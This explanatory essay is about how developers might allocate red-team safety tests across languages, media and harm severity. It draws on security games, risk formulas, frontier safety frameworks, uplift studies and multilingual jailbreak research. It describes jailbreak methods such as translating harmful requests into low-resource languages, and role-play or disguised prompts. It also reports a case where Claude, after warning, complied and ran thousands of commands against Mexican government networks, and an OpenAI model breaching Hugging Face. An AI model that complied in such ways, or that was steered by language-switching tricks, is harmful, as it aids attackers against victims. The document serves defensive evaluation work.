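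Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses each night. A burglary is worth $6,000 at the large warehouse and $3,000 at the small one, and a burglar who meets the guard gets nothing. If the guard always watches the large warehouse, the burglar takes $3,000 from the small one. If the guard chooses at random each night, with a two-thirds chance of watching the large warehouse, a burglary at either one is worth $2,000 on average. This is true even if the burglar knows the odds, as long as he doesn't know where the guard is that night.

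In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) report that the US Federal Air Marshals Service, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have all used such games to plan patrols. They propose using them to assign evaluators to AI systems. The targets would be subject areas such as coding, medicine and law, which can differ in both failure rate and harm. For example, coding answers might fail more often than medical ones but do less harm. The resources would be human experts and weaker language models, each with their own strengths and costs. The solution to the game would set how much effort each area receives, and the evaluators would then red-team their assigned areas as usual. The "attacker" could be a real person looking for lightly tested areas, or a way to represent the developer's uncertainty about where the failures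 are.

Kim and colleagues list several unsolved problems. Developers would need to quantify the payoffs, including those for rare disasters. Human and automated reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, many tasks span several subject areas, and there is little data on how attackers behave.

Random patrols are also a poor model for testing before release. Once a model is public, an attacker can try several cells and find the one that the testers skipped, like a burglar who can see where the guard is standing. That burglar would average $4,000 a night against the random schedule, but only $3,000 if the guard always watched the large warehouse. Random checks make more sense for monitoring after release, when users can't tell which conversations the developer will examine. Kim and colleagues suggest using the games at that stage as well.

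### Predicting where attackers will go

Evaluators could instead estimate how likely attackers are to use each cell, perhaps from records of past misuse, and weight their tests accordingly. Specialists in counterterrorism argued over a similar method around 2010. It calculates risk as

Risk = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*S* | *A*) × *C*,

where *P*(*A*) is the probability of an attack, *P*(*S* | *A*) is the probability that it succeeds if someone attempts it, and *C* is the harm from a successful attack. For a cell, these would be the chance that attackers choose it, its failure rate and the severity of the harm. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of such probabilities by the US Department of Homeland Security.

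Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that an attacker who learns the defender's estimates can make them wrong. If a defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely and the attacker sees the list, the attacker might avoid the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they look too hard. The attacker would then choose the middle one, and the attacks ranked most likely would never happen. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed, in which case the ranking would come true even if it had been generated at random.

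Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another example from Brown and Cox, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. Defending against only one plan would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, while splitting the defences would cut the deaths from either plan to 200,000. Plan B seems the better choice for the attacker, but splitting the defences saves more lives than defending only against B if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it would not, and the attacker would then turn to A. On average, splitting the defences saves 576,000 lives, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

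This kind of research is much easier against a chatbot than against a port or an airport, because anyone can send a chatbot the same request in ten languages in a few minutes.

Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invented a history in which type B attacks worked better than type A for both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary ones (10% against 5%). Yet 46% of all type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, because elite attackers had carried out most of the type A attacks and ordinary attackers nearly all of type B. A defender who relied on the overall rates and strengthened the defences against A would push both groups towards the method that worked better for them. Misuse records for a chatbot could have the same flaw. If the most skilled attackers write in English, the chatbot's defences in English will look weaker, compared with those in Swahili, than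 they are.

Ezell and colleagues had already acknowledged that terrorists adapt. They recommended starting with a baseline of current defences and what is known about the attackers, then reassessing the probabilities after each new defence. They said a defender can seldom tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, let alone changed their plans in response, so they wanted decision-makers to see both the baseline and the revised estimates.

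Ezell and a co-author, Andrew Collins, responded to the criticism in a letter, arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

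Brown and Cox were right about the logic, but their counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong. In it, splitting the defences saves only about 7% more lives. They also note that defending only against B is correct if the attacker's research reveals little. Resolving the dispute therefore depends on how much attackers learn before they choose. Attackers could learn a great deal about chatbots, though many may not bother.

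*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) favoured models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response, as in a Stackelberg game. Brown and Cox later recommended considering every set of attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the plan whose worst expected loss is smallest. By this reasoning, an evaluator who has no idea which cell an attacker will choose should prepare for the worst one.

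### Minimax allocation

Minimax allocation divides the tests so as to make the worst cell as safe as possible. To apply it to the five-cell example, suppose that each test leads to a repair that removes about 0.5% of the failures remaining in its cell. After *n* tests, a cell that began with failure rate *p* has a rate of

*p* × exp(−*n*/200).

About 139 tests then halve the failure rate, since 200 × ln 2 = 138.6.

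The developer starts with the worst cell and tests it until it is no worse than the next worst. The first 139 tests reduce Yoruba with images from 20% to 10%, level with spoken Egyptian Arabic. Another 139 tests in each of these two cells reduce both to 5%, level with Swahili text. Reducing all three to 2% takes another 183 tests in each. That leaves about 34 of the 1,000 tests, which the developer divides equally among those three cells and Hindi text.

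| Cell | Failure rate before | Tests | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| Hindi text | 2% | 9 | 1.9% |
| Swahili text | 5% | 192 | 1.9% |
| Spoken Egyptian Arabic | 10% | 330 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba with images | 20% | 469 | 1.9% |

No other division of the 1,000 tests gives a lower maximum, because taking tests from any of the last four cells would leave that cell above 1.9%. Proportional testing would leave Yoruba with images at 19.5%.

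An attacker who chose the worst cell used to need five attempts on average to get a harmful answer, and now needs about 52, if each attempt has an independent chance of success. The attack is slower but still possible, and the extra attempts give the developer more chances to notice it. The drawback is that English speakers, who account for 70% of use, get no improvement.

The plan depends on harmful answers being equally useful to an attacker in every cell, and on repairs in one cell not affecting another. Like Neyman's formula, it also depends on failure rates that the developer doesn't know before testing. If the true rate for Hindi text were 8% instead of 2%, nine tests would leave it at 7.6%, four times as high as in any other cell. A minimum number of tests in every cell would help catch such mistakes.

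Tests are also unlikely to be equally productive in every language. Suppose each test of Yoruba with images achieved only half as much, perhaps because few graders could explain what had gone wrong. That cell would then get 708 of the 1,000 tests, and the worst failure rate would be 3.4%. Neyman allocation gives fewer tests to a cell where they take more resources. Minimax allocation gives such a cell more, because the attacker doesn't care how hard it was to repair.

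The method requires many tests when there are many weak cells. If all 6,000 cells in the larger grid had the same failure rate, halving the maximum failure rate would take about 830,000 tests. In practice, some repairs would probably carry over between cells, which would reduce the number of tests needed.

### How long repairs take

The exponential formula never reaches zero. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, examined when a developer can expect to repair everything. Their model, from October 2026, has a fixed list of *N* possible attacks and proceeds in rounds. Three conditions must hold:

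- In every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works.
- The developer repairs whatever the testers find before the next round.
- Later changes to the system never undo a repair.

The chance that a particular attack survives *t* rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^*t*, by the same reasoning as in the rule of three. The chance that at least one of the *N* attacks survives can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. To keep this below a small probability δ, it is enough to run

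*t* ≥ ln(*N*/δ)/ε

rounds. With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of finding each one per round and δ = 0.05, this gives ln(20,000)/0.01, or 991 rounds. The developer can then be 95% confident of having repaired every attack on the list. (The formula rounds up slightly; 986 rounds would do.)

The number of attacks matters little. Doubling it to 2,000 adds only about 70 rounds, whereas halving ε to 0.005 doubles the total to 1,981. The slowest part is finding the attack that testers are least likely to come across, which can take a very long time in a long tail. Suppose testers work in one cell per round and visit Yoruba with images in one round out of 200, in line with its share of use. Even if they have a 1% chance of finding a given attack on each visit, ε falls to 0.00005, and the formula requires about 198,000 rounds. If they never test that cell, the guarantee no longer holds.

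Testing goes faster when each repair fixes many attacks. Majumdar and Chavan consider testers who draw one attack at random from the list in each round. Finding and repairing 1,000 attacks one by one would take 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks came in 50 families of 20, and repairing any member fixed its whole family, the average would be 225 rounds. A repair that worked for a request in every language would therefore be far more useful than one that worked only in Yoruba.

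The assumptions about repair are demanding. Sinha and colleagues note that many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For instance, researchers have worked for more than a decade on images altered to fool classifiers, with little progress. The model can allow for repairs that sometimes fail. If each repair worked half the time and failed attempts did no damage, the 991 rounds would become 1,981. But further training can also weaken existing safeguards, which the model doesn't account for.

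The guarantee also fails if new attacks keep appearing. Developers add languages, allow longer conversations and connect models to new tools, and each change creates attacks that were impossible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the developer will still eventually repair every attack, as long as testers always have some minimum chance of finding it, but there may never be a time when all of them are repaired. Suppose one new attack appears in each round and testers have a 1% chance per round of finding each open attack. Each attack then stays open for 100 rounds on average, so about 100 are open at any time, however long the programme has been running, and an attacker needs only one.

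A developer might still be able to make attacks unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game in which the developer invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search. Let *m* be the rate at which the developer discovers weaknesses, and μ the rate at which it repairs them once an attacker has got in. A rational attacker gives up when

*m* × μ ≥ *vr*/*c*,

where *v* is the value of a working attack per unit of time, *r* is how quickly each unit of effort finds one, and *c* is the cost of that effort. If the developer reaches only a quarter of this threshold, the attacker gets in first half the time. Cheap translation makes searching more productive, which raises *r*, and doubling *r* doubles the threshold. Full deterrence may cost more than the harm it would prevent, in which case the developer does better to accept some risk.

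### The languages attackers write in

All of this assumes that attackers look for the weakest cell. AI companies' threat reports on banned accounts offer some evidence on whether they do. The table lists eight operations from three OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

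| Operation | Report | Language of prompts or source text | Language of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and malware | October 2025 | Chinese | Chinese, English, Japanese |
| Phishing and malware | October 2025 | Korean | Korean |
| "Stop News" propaganda | October 2025 | Russian | French, English |
| Emails to US officials and analysts | February 2026 | Chinese | English |
| Defence of an alleged cult leader | February 2026 | Russian, English | Argentinian Spanish |
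| "Rybar" propaganda | February 2026 | Russian | Russian, English, Spanish |
| Posts against US data centres | June 2026 | Chinese | English, Chinese |
| Posts against US tariffs | June 2026 | Chinese | English, Italian, Japanese, Chinese |

The operators wrote in Chinese, Russian, Korean and English, none of which is a low-resource language. Most seem to have written prompts in their working language and asked for output in their targets' language. An operator's nationality doesn't always predict the prompt language, though. OpenAI also banned an account that probably originated in Russia but whose user wrote prompts mainly in English, to produce articles about African politics. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports further bans in October 2026.

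These groups can clearly switch languages easily. Most of the scammers' exchanges with ChatGPT involved simple tasks such as translation, according to OpenAI. One scam network, probably based in Cambodia, used the model to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. But the groups used translation to reach victims and run their businesses, and nothing in the reports suggests that they were looking for a language with weaker safeguards.

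Some attackers turned to other tools. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without its model. OpenAI has also found a growing number of groups that use several companies' models. Making a model as safe in Yoruba as in English would do little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere in their own language.

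The most serious case with a known prompt language was an attack on Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal (2026) reported in February that an unknown person had carried it out using Anthropic's Claude, with prompts written in Spanish. Gambit Security, which uncovered the thefts, said the attacker had taken 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter information. A news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* said Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by April, Gambit had counted at least nine affected public bodies and 195 million stolen records.

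This case shows that a developer's tests can omit a language that attackers use. Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 with single harmful requests in seven languages, and Spanish was not one of them. Spanish is widely used, so this attack didn't come from the long tail. There is also no evidence that the attacker chose Spanish because safeguards were weaker in that language, or that the same requests would have failed in English.

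These cases are a skewed sample. Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and if their monitoring is also weaker in Yoruba, they are most likely to miss the attackers who exploit it. People running propaganda campaigns or scams also need a steady supply of fluent text, which gives them a reason to use a language they know well. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only one answer and has more reason to search for a weak cell.

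Even that person would have to weigh how easy an answer is to get against how good it is. Models tend to be less accurate in low-resource languages, so a harmful answer may also be wrong. If only a quarter of the harmful answers in Yoruba with images were good enough to use, the rate of usable harmful answers in that cell would be 5%. Spoken Egyptian Arabic, at 10%, would be the better choice if all of its harmful answers were usable.

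Public evidence gives developers good reason to test thoroughly in the languages that known attackers use. The case for testing the rarest cells first depends on attackers being more calculating than most of those in the reports. Developers could look for such attackers in their own records by checking how often users resend a refused request in another language.

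## Testing where a failure would do the most harm

A failure rate gives the same weight to a chatbot spoiling a cake by wrongly converting cups to grams as to a chatbot helping someone grow a dangerous virus, which could contribute to an epidemic. Evaluators who want to prevent as much harm as possible therefore also need to consider severity, which is how much harm one failure would do if someone believed or used the output.

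The expected harm from a cell in a year is

*N* × *p* × *S*,

where *N* is the number of conversations, *p* is the failure rate and *S* is the average severity of a failure. In the five-cell example, use varied by a factor of 140 and failure rates by a factor of 20. Severity can vary by a factor of millions, which would swamp both.

The severity of a failure depends mostly on the subject of the conversation. An epidemic that began with an AI's instructions in Yoruba would spread to people who don't speak Yoruba, so the number of Yoruba speakers is a poor guide to the harm.

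### One disaster against ten thousand small failures

Suppose a system produces 10,000 minor failures a year, each causing 1 unit of harm. It also has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cause 10 million units. The minor failures cause 10,000 units of harm a year, while the disaster causes 100,000 a year on average. If the true chance of disaster is 100 times lower, its expected harm is only 1,000 units a year, less than that of the minor failures.

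| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm from disaster | Harm from minor failures | Best number of tests for the disaster, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 730 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 270 |

The last column assumes, as in the minimax example, that each test leads to a repair that removes about 0.5% of the remaining harm from the kind of failure it targets. In the first row, the developer uses 461 tests to reduce the disaster's expected harm to 10,000 units, then splits the other 539 equally between the disaster and minor failures. About 5,200 units of expected harm remain. Using all 1,000 tests on the disaster would leave about 10,700, almost all from minor failures. If repairs have diminishing returns, even a risk ten times as large should not get the whole budget.

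A developer can't learn from experience which row is right. By the rule of three, ruling out a yearly chance above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. Tests can measure how often a model gives dangerous help, but the chance of a disaster also depends on how many people try to cause one and whether they can get the materials.

If a developer thinks the disaster's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average probability is 0.505% and the expected harm is 50,500 units. Picking 0.1%, the midpoint in orders of magnitude, would understate that harm and make the two risks look equal. The disaster ranks first as long as the higher estimate has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, so uncertainty over orders of magnitude tends to favour working on the disaster.

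The same arithmetic can give too much weight to speculation, because anyone can move a scenario up the list by imagining it ten times worse. Probability estimates may be biased too. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, well-publicised failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk, compared with less striking but more common ones.

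Past losses can also understate the expected harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that the damage per cyberattack probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which rare catastrophes make up much of the expected harm. For example, if 999 attacks in 1,000 cause 1 unit of damage and the other causes 10,000, the average is about 11 units. A random sample of 100 attacks has a 90% chance of including only the smaller ones, and an analyst with such a sample would estimate the average at 1 unit.

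### What the frontier frameworks put first

Leading AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing the worst risks from their most capable models. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework is meant to address risks "in proportion to their severity".

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement as the categories with established tests and safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from automated AI research and misaligned models. The first two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests whether its models can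 help with them.

The order of testing depends on more than severity. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how OpenAI meets new legal requirements, prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. Nuclear weapons could also kill enormous numbers of people, but OpenAI points out that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to obtain. These barriers make a successful attack less likely, and the secrecy also prevents OpenAI from fully studying the risk.

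Developers set very different thresholds for severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

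In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company published severity or probability scores for its risk models, which describe how a particular harm might happen. None expressed the risk it would tolerate as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI, for instance, described the harm it wanted to avoid but didn't say what probability of that harm it would accept.

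Two companies came closer to a method for ranking risks. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability. Neither company connected its ratings to specific scenarios. No framework set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.)

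Outsiders therefore can't check whether a developer divides its tests according to its own estimates of harm. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, and some companies may do more careful calculations in private. OpenAI now says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, though its published risk tiers only describe in words what a model can do.

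The frameworks are also changing quickly. Anthropic and Google have revised theirs since the assessment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that another model, Astra, was the company's first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Estimates made even a year earlier of the chance of a severe cyberattack would need revision.

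### How scores can misrank risks

Multiplying severity by probability is correct when both are real quantities. Many organisations multiply scores instead, and this can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose an evaluator scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, and each extra point represents a tenfold increase. If the evaluator multiplies the scores, a rare catastrophe with likelihood 1 and severity 5 gets a 5, and a moderate risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 ranks higher with a 6. But the catastrophe is 100 times as severe and a tenth as likely, so its expected harm is ten times as large. Multiplying also undervalues common minor harms, which score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. The evaluator should add the scores instead, because they work as exponents of ten, and adding exponents multiplies the underlying quantities.

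Real probabilities can mislead too if they refer to different events. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that harm can look improbable for a single interaction but very probable for a whole population over a year. If the system in the example handles a billion conversations a year, its 10,000 minor failures amount to 1 in 100,000 conversations. An evaluator who compared that 0.001% with the 1% yearly chance of disaster would wrongly conclude that the disaster was more likely, when its chance per conversation is 1 in 100 billion.

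Another choice is which end of an uncertain range to use. Using the upper end is more cautious, while using the lower end avoids unnecessary requirements. In the example, the range of 0.01% to 1% is so wide that this choice determines which risk ranks first.

Multiplying the average probability of a disaster by its average severity can give the wrong expected harm when the two are related, even if both averages are accurate. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is either 0.01% or 1%, the harm it would cause is either 1 million or 19 million units, and each value has an even chance of being right. The averages are 0.505% and 10 million, and their product is 50,500. If a more capable model makes disasters both more likely and larger, so that the two high values go together, the expected harm is 95,050. If the more likely disaster is the smaller one, perhaps because weaker weapons are easier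 to make, the expected harm is only 5,950. This is less than the 10,000 units from minor failures, so the ranking reverses although neither average has changed.

Better estimates are hard to get. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used human experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers in only one of its risk models, because suitable experts were scarce and the process was demanding. For the other models, it used language models to simulate a panel of experts. It also suggests that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm will exceed some amount to a single expected value. An evaluator could rank the risks using the low end of each range, rank them again using the high end, and commit most of the tests only where the order stays the same.

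### Measuring uplift

A model can break its developer's rules without making anyone more dangerous. If it repeats a passage about a toxin from a widely available textbook, a standard safety test might record a failure, but a would-be poisoner has gained almost nothing. For severe misuse, evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could already get. The Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring uplift for CBRN and advanced cyber risks against a baseline of the information, expertise, time and tools a user would have without the model.

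If a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the expected extra harm in a year is

*A* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *S*,

where *A* is the number of attempts and *S* is now the harm from one successful attack. Ten attempts a year, with the chance of success rising from 0.1% to 0.2%, would add about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster. If the chance rose from 0.001% to 0.002%, the model would again have doubled it, but would add only 0.01 points. These are the two probabilities that gave opposite rankings in the earlier example. A ratio on its own can't show how much harm a model adds.

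The best-known type of uplift study compares people who have a language model with people who have only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made this comparison for novices on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that experts had taken. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. An attacker more skilled at prompting might gain more.

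These tasks involved no hands-on laboratory work, and someone who correctly answers every question about growing a virus can still contaminate the culture. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and were brief or had ten or fewer participants.

Human studies are slow, so developers also use automated tests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes using both. Amazon's automated tests included 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, as well as problems on troubleshooting virology experiments. Faster tests like these can show which models or languages need a human study.

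Uplift also depends on what the baseline includes.

| Framework | Who receives the help | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, second CBRN tier | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, CBRN threshold | People or groups with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

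Measuring uplift against a fixed baseline keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 1 percentage point, the tenth adds 10 points compared with a world without any of them, but only 1 point compared with its predecessor. However, some frameworks allow developers to consider what competitors' models already offer when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

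### Uplift in different languages

A harmful answer in a low-resource language is of little use to someone trying to cause harm if it is wrong. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that models were less accurate on reasoning problems in lower-resource languages. Reasoning scores don't measure how well a model explains a laboratory procedure, but a model that reasons badly in a language probably gives less reliable technical help in it.

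The baseline also changes with the language. For example, a person who reads only English might have a 30% chance of completing some technical task using the internet, and a 60% chance with a model. A person who reads only Swahili finds much less material online, and might have a 5% chance using the internet and a 45% chance with the model. The model is worse in Swahili but gives more uplift there, 40 points compared with 30 in English. For someone who reads both languages and turns to Swahili because the model refuses in English, the uplift is 15 points, from 30% using the internet in English to 45% with the model in Swahili. The Frontier Model Forum calls for a separate baseline in each language, including what a web search in that language would find.

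The Forum adds that an answer may help an attacker more in a country with few controls on biological materials. Tests in English can also miss knowledge that a model learned mainly from sources in other languages.

Evaluators can test what a model is able to do separately from what it is willing to do. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes such tests of a Swiss open model. For subjects involving malicious users, the developers also tested an "abliterated" version, whose refusals they had removed, to check directly for dangerous capabilities. They used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and chose Serbian because it is a low-resource language with a different alphabet. They also gave early access to outside specialists, including a Swiss government laboratory for CBRN threats.

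This approach can save many tests. On the grid of 6,000 cells, three high-severity subjects in 100 languages and three media make 900 cells. If tests without refusals showed that the model could provide dangerous help in only 30 languages, 270 cells would remain. At 300 tests per cell, that would be 81,000 instead of the 1.8 million for the full grid. The evaluator would need a safety margin when ruling out languages, because users may get more from a model than testers did and the next version may be more capable. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of capability tests as a lower bound.

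The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers of coverage: full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for more languages, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource ones. It recommends a wider range of languages for jailbreak tests, since attackers can use any language. High-severity tests are unusually hard to translate because export controls may restrict who can see the prompts, and every extra translator or translation service could leak dangerous details. Graders also need to know both the language and the science.

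### Who tests for common harms

The main objection to severity weighting is that testers who focus on catastrophes will test too little for common harms. A person in despair who asks a chatbot for advice needs a safe answer whether or not the model can help someone make a weapon. Plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT's conversations with suicidal users allege that bad answers contributed to deaths.

The frameworks don't cover such harms well. If bad advice contributed to 60 separate deaths in a year, the total would exceed 50, but no single incident would reach OpenAI's threshold. To qualify for the Preparedness Framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises the framework for covering only specific, named threats that meet all five conditions. Stelling and colleagues found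 almost no commitments to look for unknown kinds of risk in the 12 frameworks.

Calling common failures minor can also hide serious cases among them. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 minor failures each year involve distressed users and do 5,000 units of harm each. Those 20 add 100,000 units, as much as the disaster at its higher estimate. An evaluator who assigned one severity to the whole group would miss this harm.

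Developers reply that other teams and budgets cover these harms. Anthropic says its usage policy and research on societal impacts address concerns outside its scaling policy, and Google says the same of its wider responsibility practices. Testing for different harms does require different people. A virologist can't easily do the work of a counsellor who speaks Hausa, so cutting biological tests wouldn't automatically improve tests of advice in Hausa.

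Common failures leave many examples in a developer's records, so monitoring after release can catch some that testers missed. If a failure contributes to an epidemic, the developer may be unable to correct it in time, which is a good reason to devote more of the testing before release to severe risks. But monitoring comes too late for the first distressed user who receives a dangerous answer, and it works less well in languages that the developer's reviewers and software handle poorly.

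The reply is convincing only if the second team exists and has enough money, which outsiders can rarely verify. Even the organisation of work on catastrophic risks can be unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Teams with separate budgets can still conflict, because both may need the same few Hausa-speaking graders and both have to finish before the same release date. The earlier calculation assigned 270 of the 1,000 tests to minor failures, even when the disaster's expected harm was ten times as large. A developer could protect that share by reserving graders' time for common harms before the severe-risk tests begin, and could publish the number of tests in each language for both kinds of harm.

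## Are models less safe in rarely tested languages?

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) found that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 1% for the same requests in English. Much of the case for testing the tail depends on whether gaps like this still exist. In the five-cell example, Yoruba with images failed 20 times as often as English text. If the real ratio is closer to 1, an attacker gains little by switching languages, and usage shares are a good enough guide to where failures occur.

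Most published work still reports that models are less safe in rarely tested languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes consistent findings that models become less safe as a language's resources decrease. But recent tests of newer models have produced conflicting results.

### Small gaps on an old test

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project by the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. In an appendix, the researchers reran MultiJail, a 2023 set of harmful prompts with human translations, on 13 models. They collected 630 responses per model in each of ten languages, 81,900 in all, and compared three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

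Across all the models, 24.5% of responses were unsafe in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. Llama 3.1-8B (a gap of 17.4 points), EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8) account for the whole difference. For the other ten, the unsafe rate was on average 0.2 points lower in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.24), which is hard to reconcile with so many responses. If the responses were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of only about 0.4 points.

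For GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was at most half a point in either direction. According to the appendix, all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but it also lists a gap of 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the claim holds only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even for those two companies, the test could have missed small gaps. If a model fails on about 5% of prompts, the margin of error on its gap is at least 1.3 points, so a true difference between 5% and 6% could easily go undetected. The prompts have also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models on them. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have at least tens of millions of speakers, so the result may not extend to smaller languages.

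### Safer in Korean, or less safe?

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* compares English with Korean, which Lee and colleagues class as a medium-resource language. The experiment has 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive military information. Specialists wrote prompts that use role-play, disguised text and other tricks, along with a checklist for each task of up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the answer. Each question is weighted 1 if the content is fairly generic, 2 if it would help someone overcome a practical obstacle, and 3 if it would directly enable severe harm.

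A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores

*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of question *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer contains that harmful content and 0 if it doesn't. The tier-weighted risk score is 100 times the average of *r* over all tasks. For example, a checklist might have weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. An answer that contains one item of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores 4/10. If the model refuses the next task, its risk score over the two tasks is 20.

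The score accounts for severity, but the most dangerous content counts only three times as much as the mildest.

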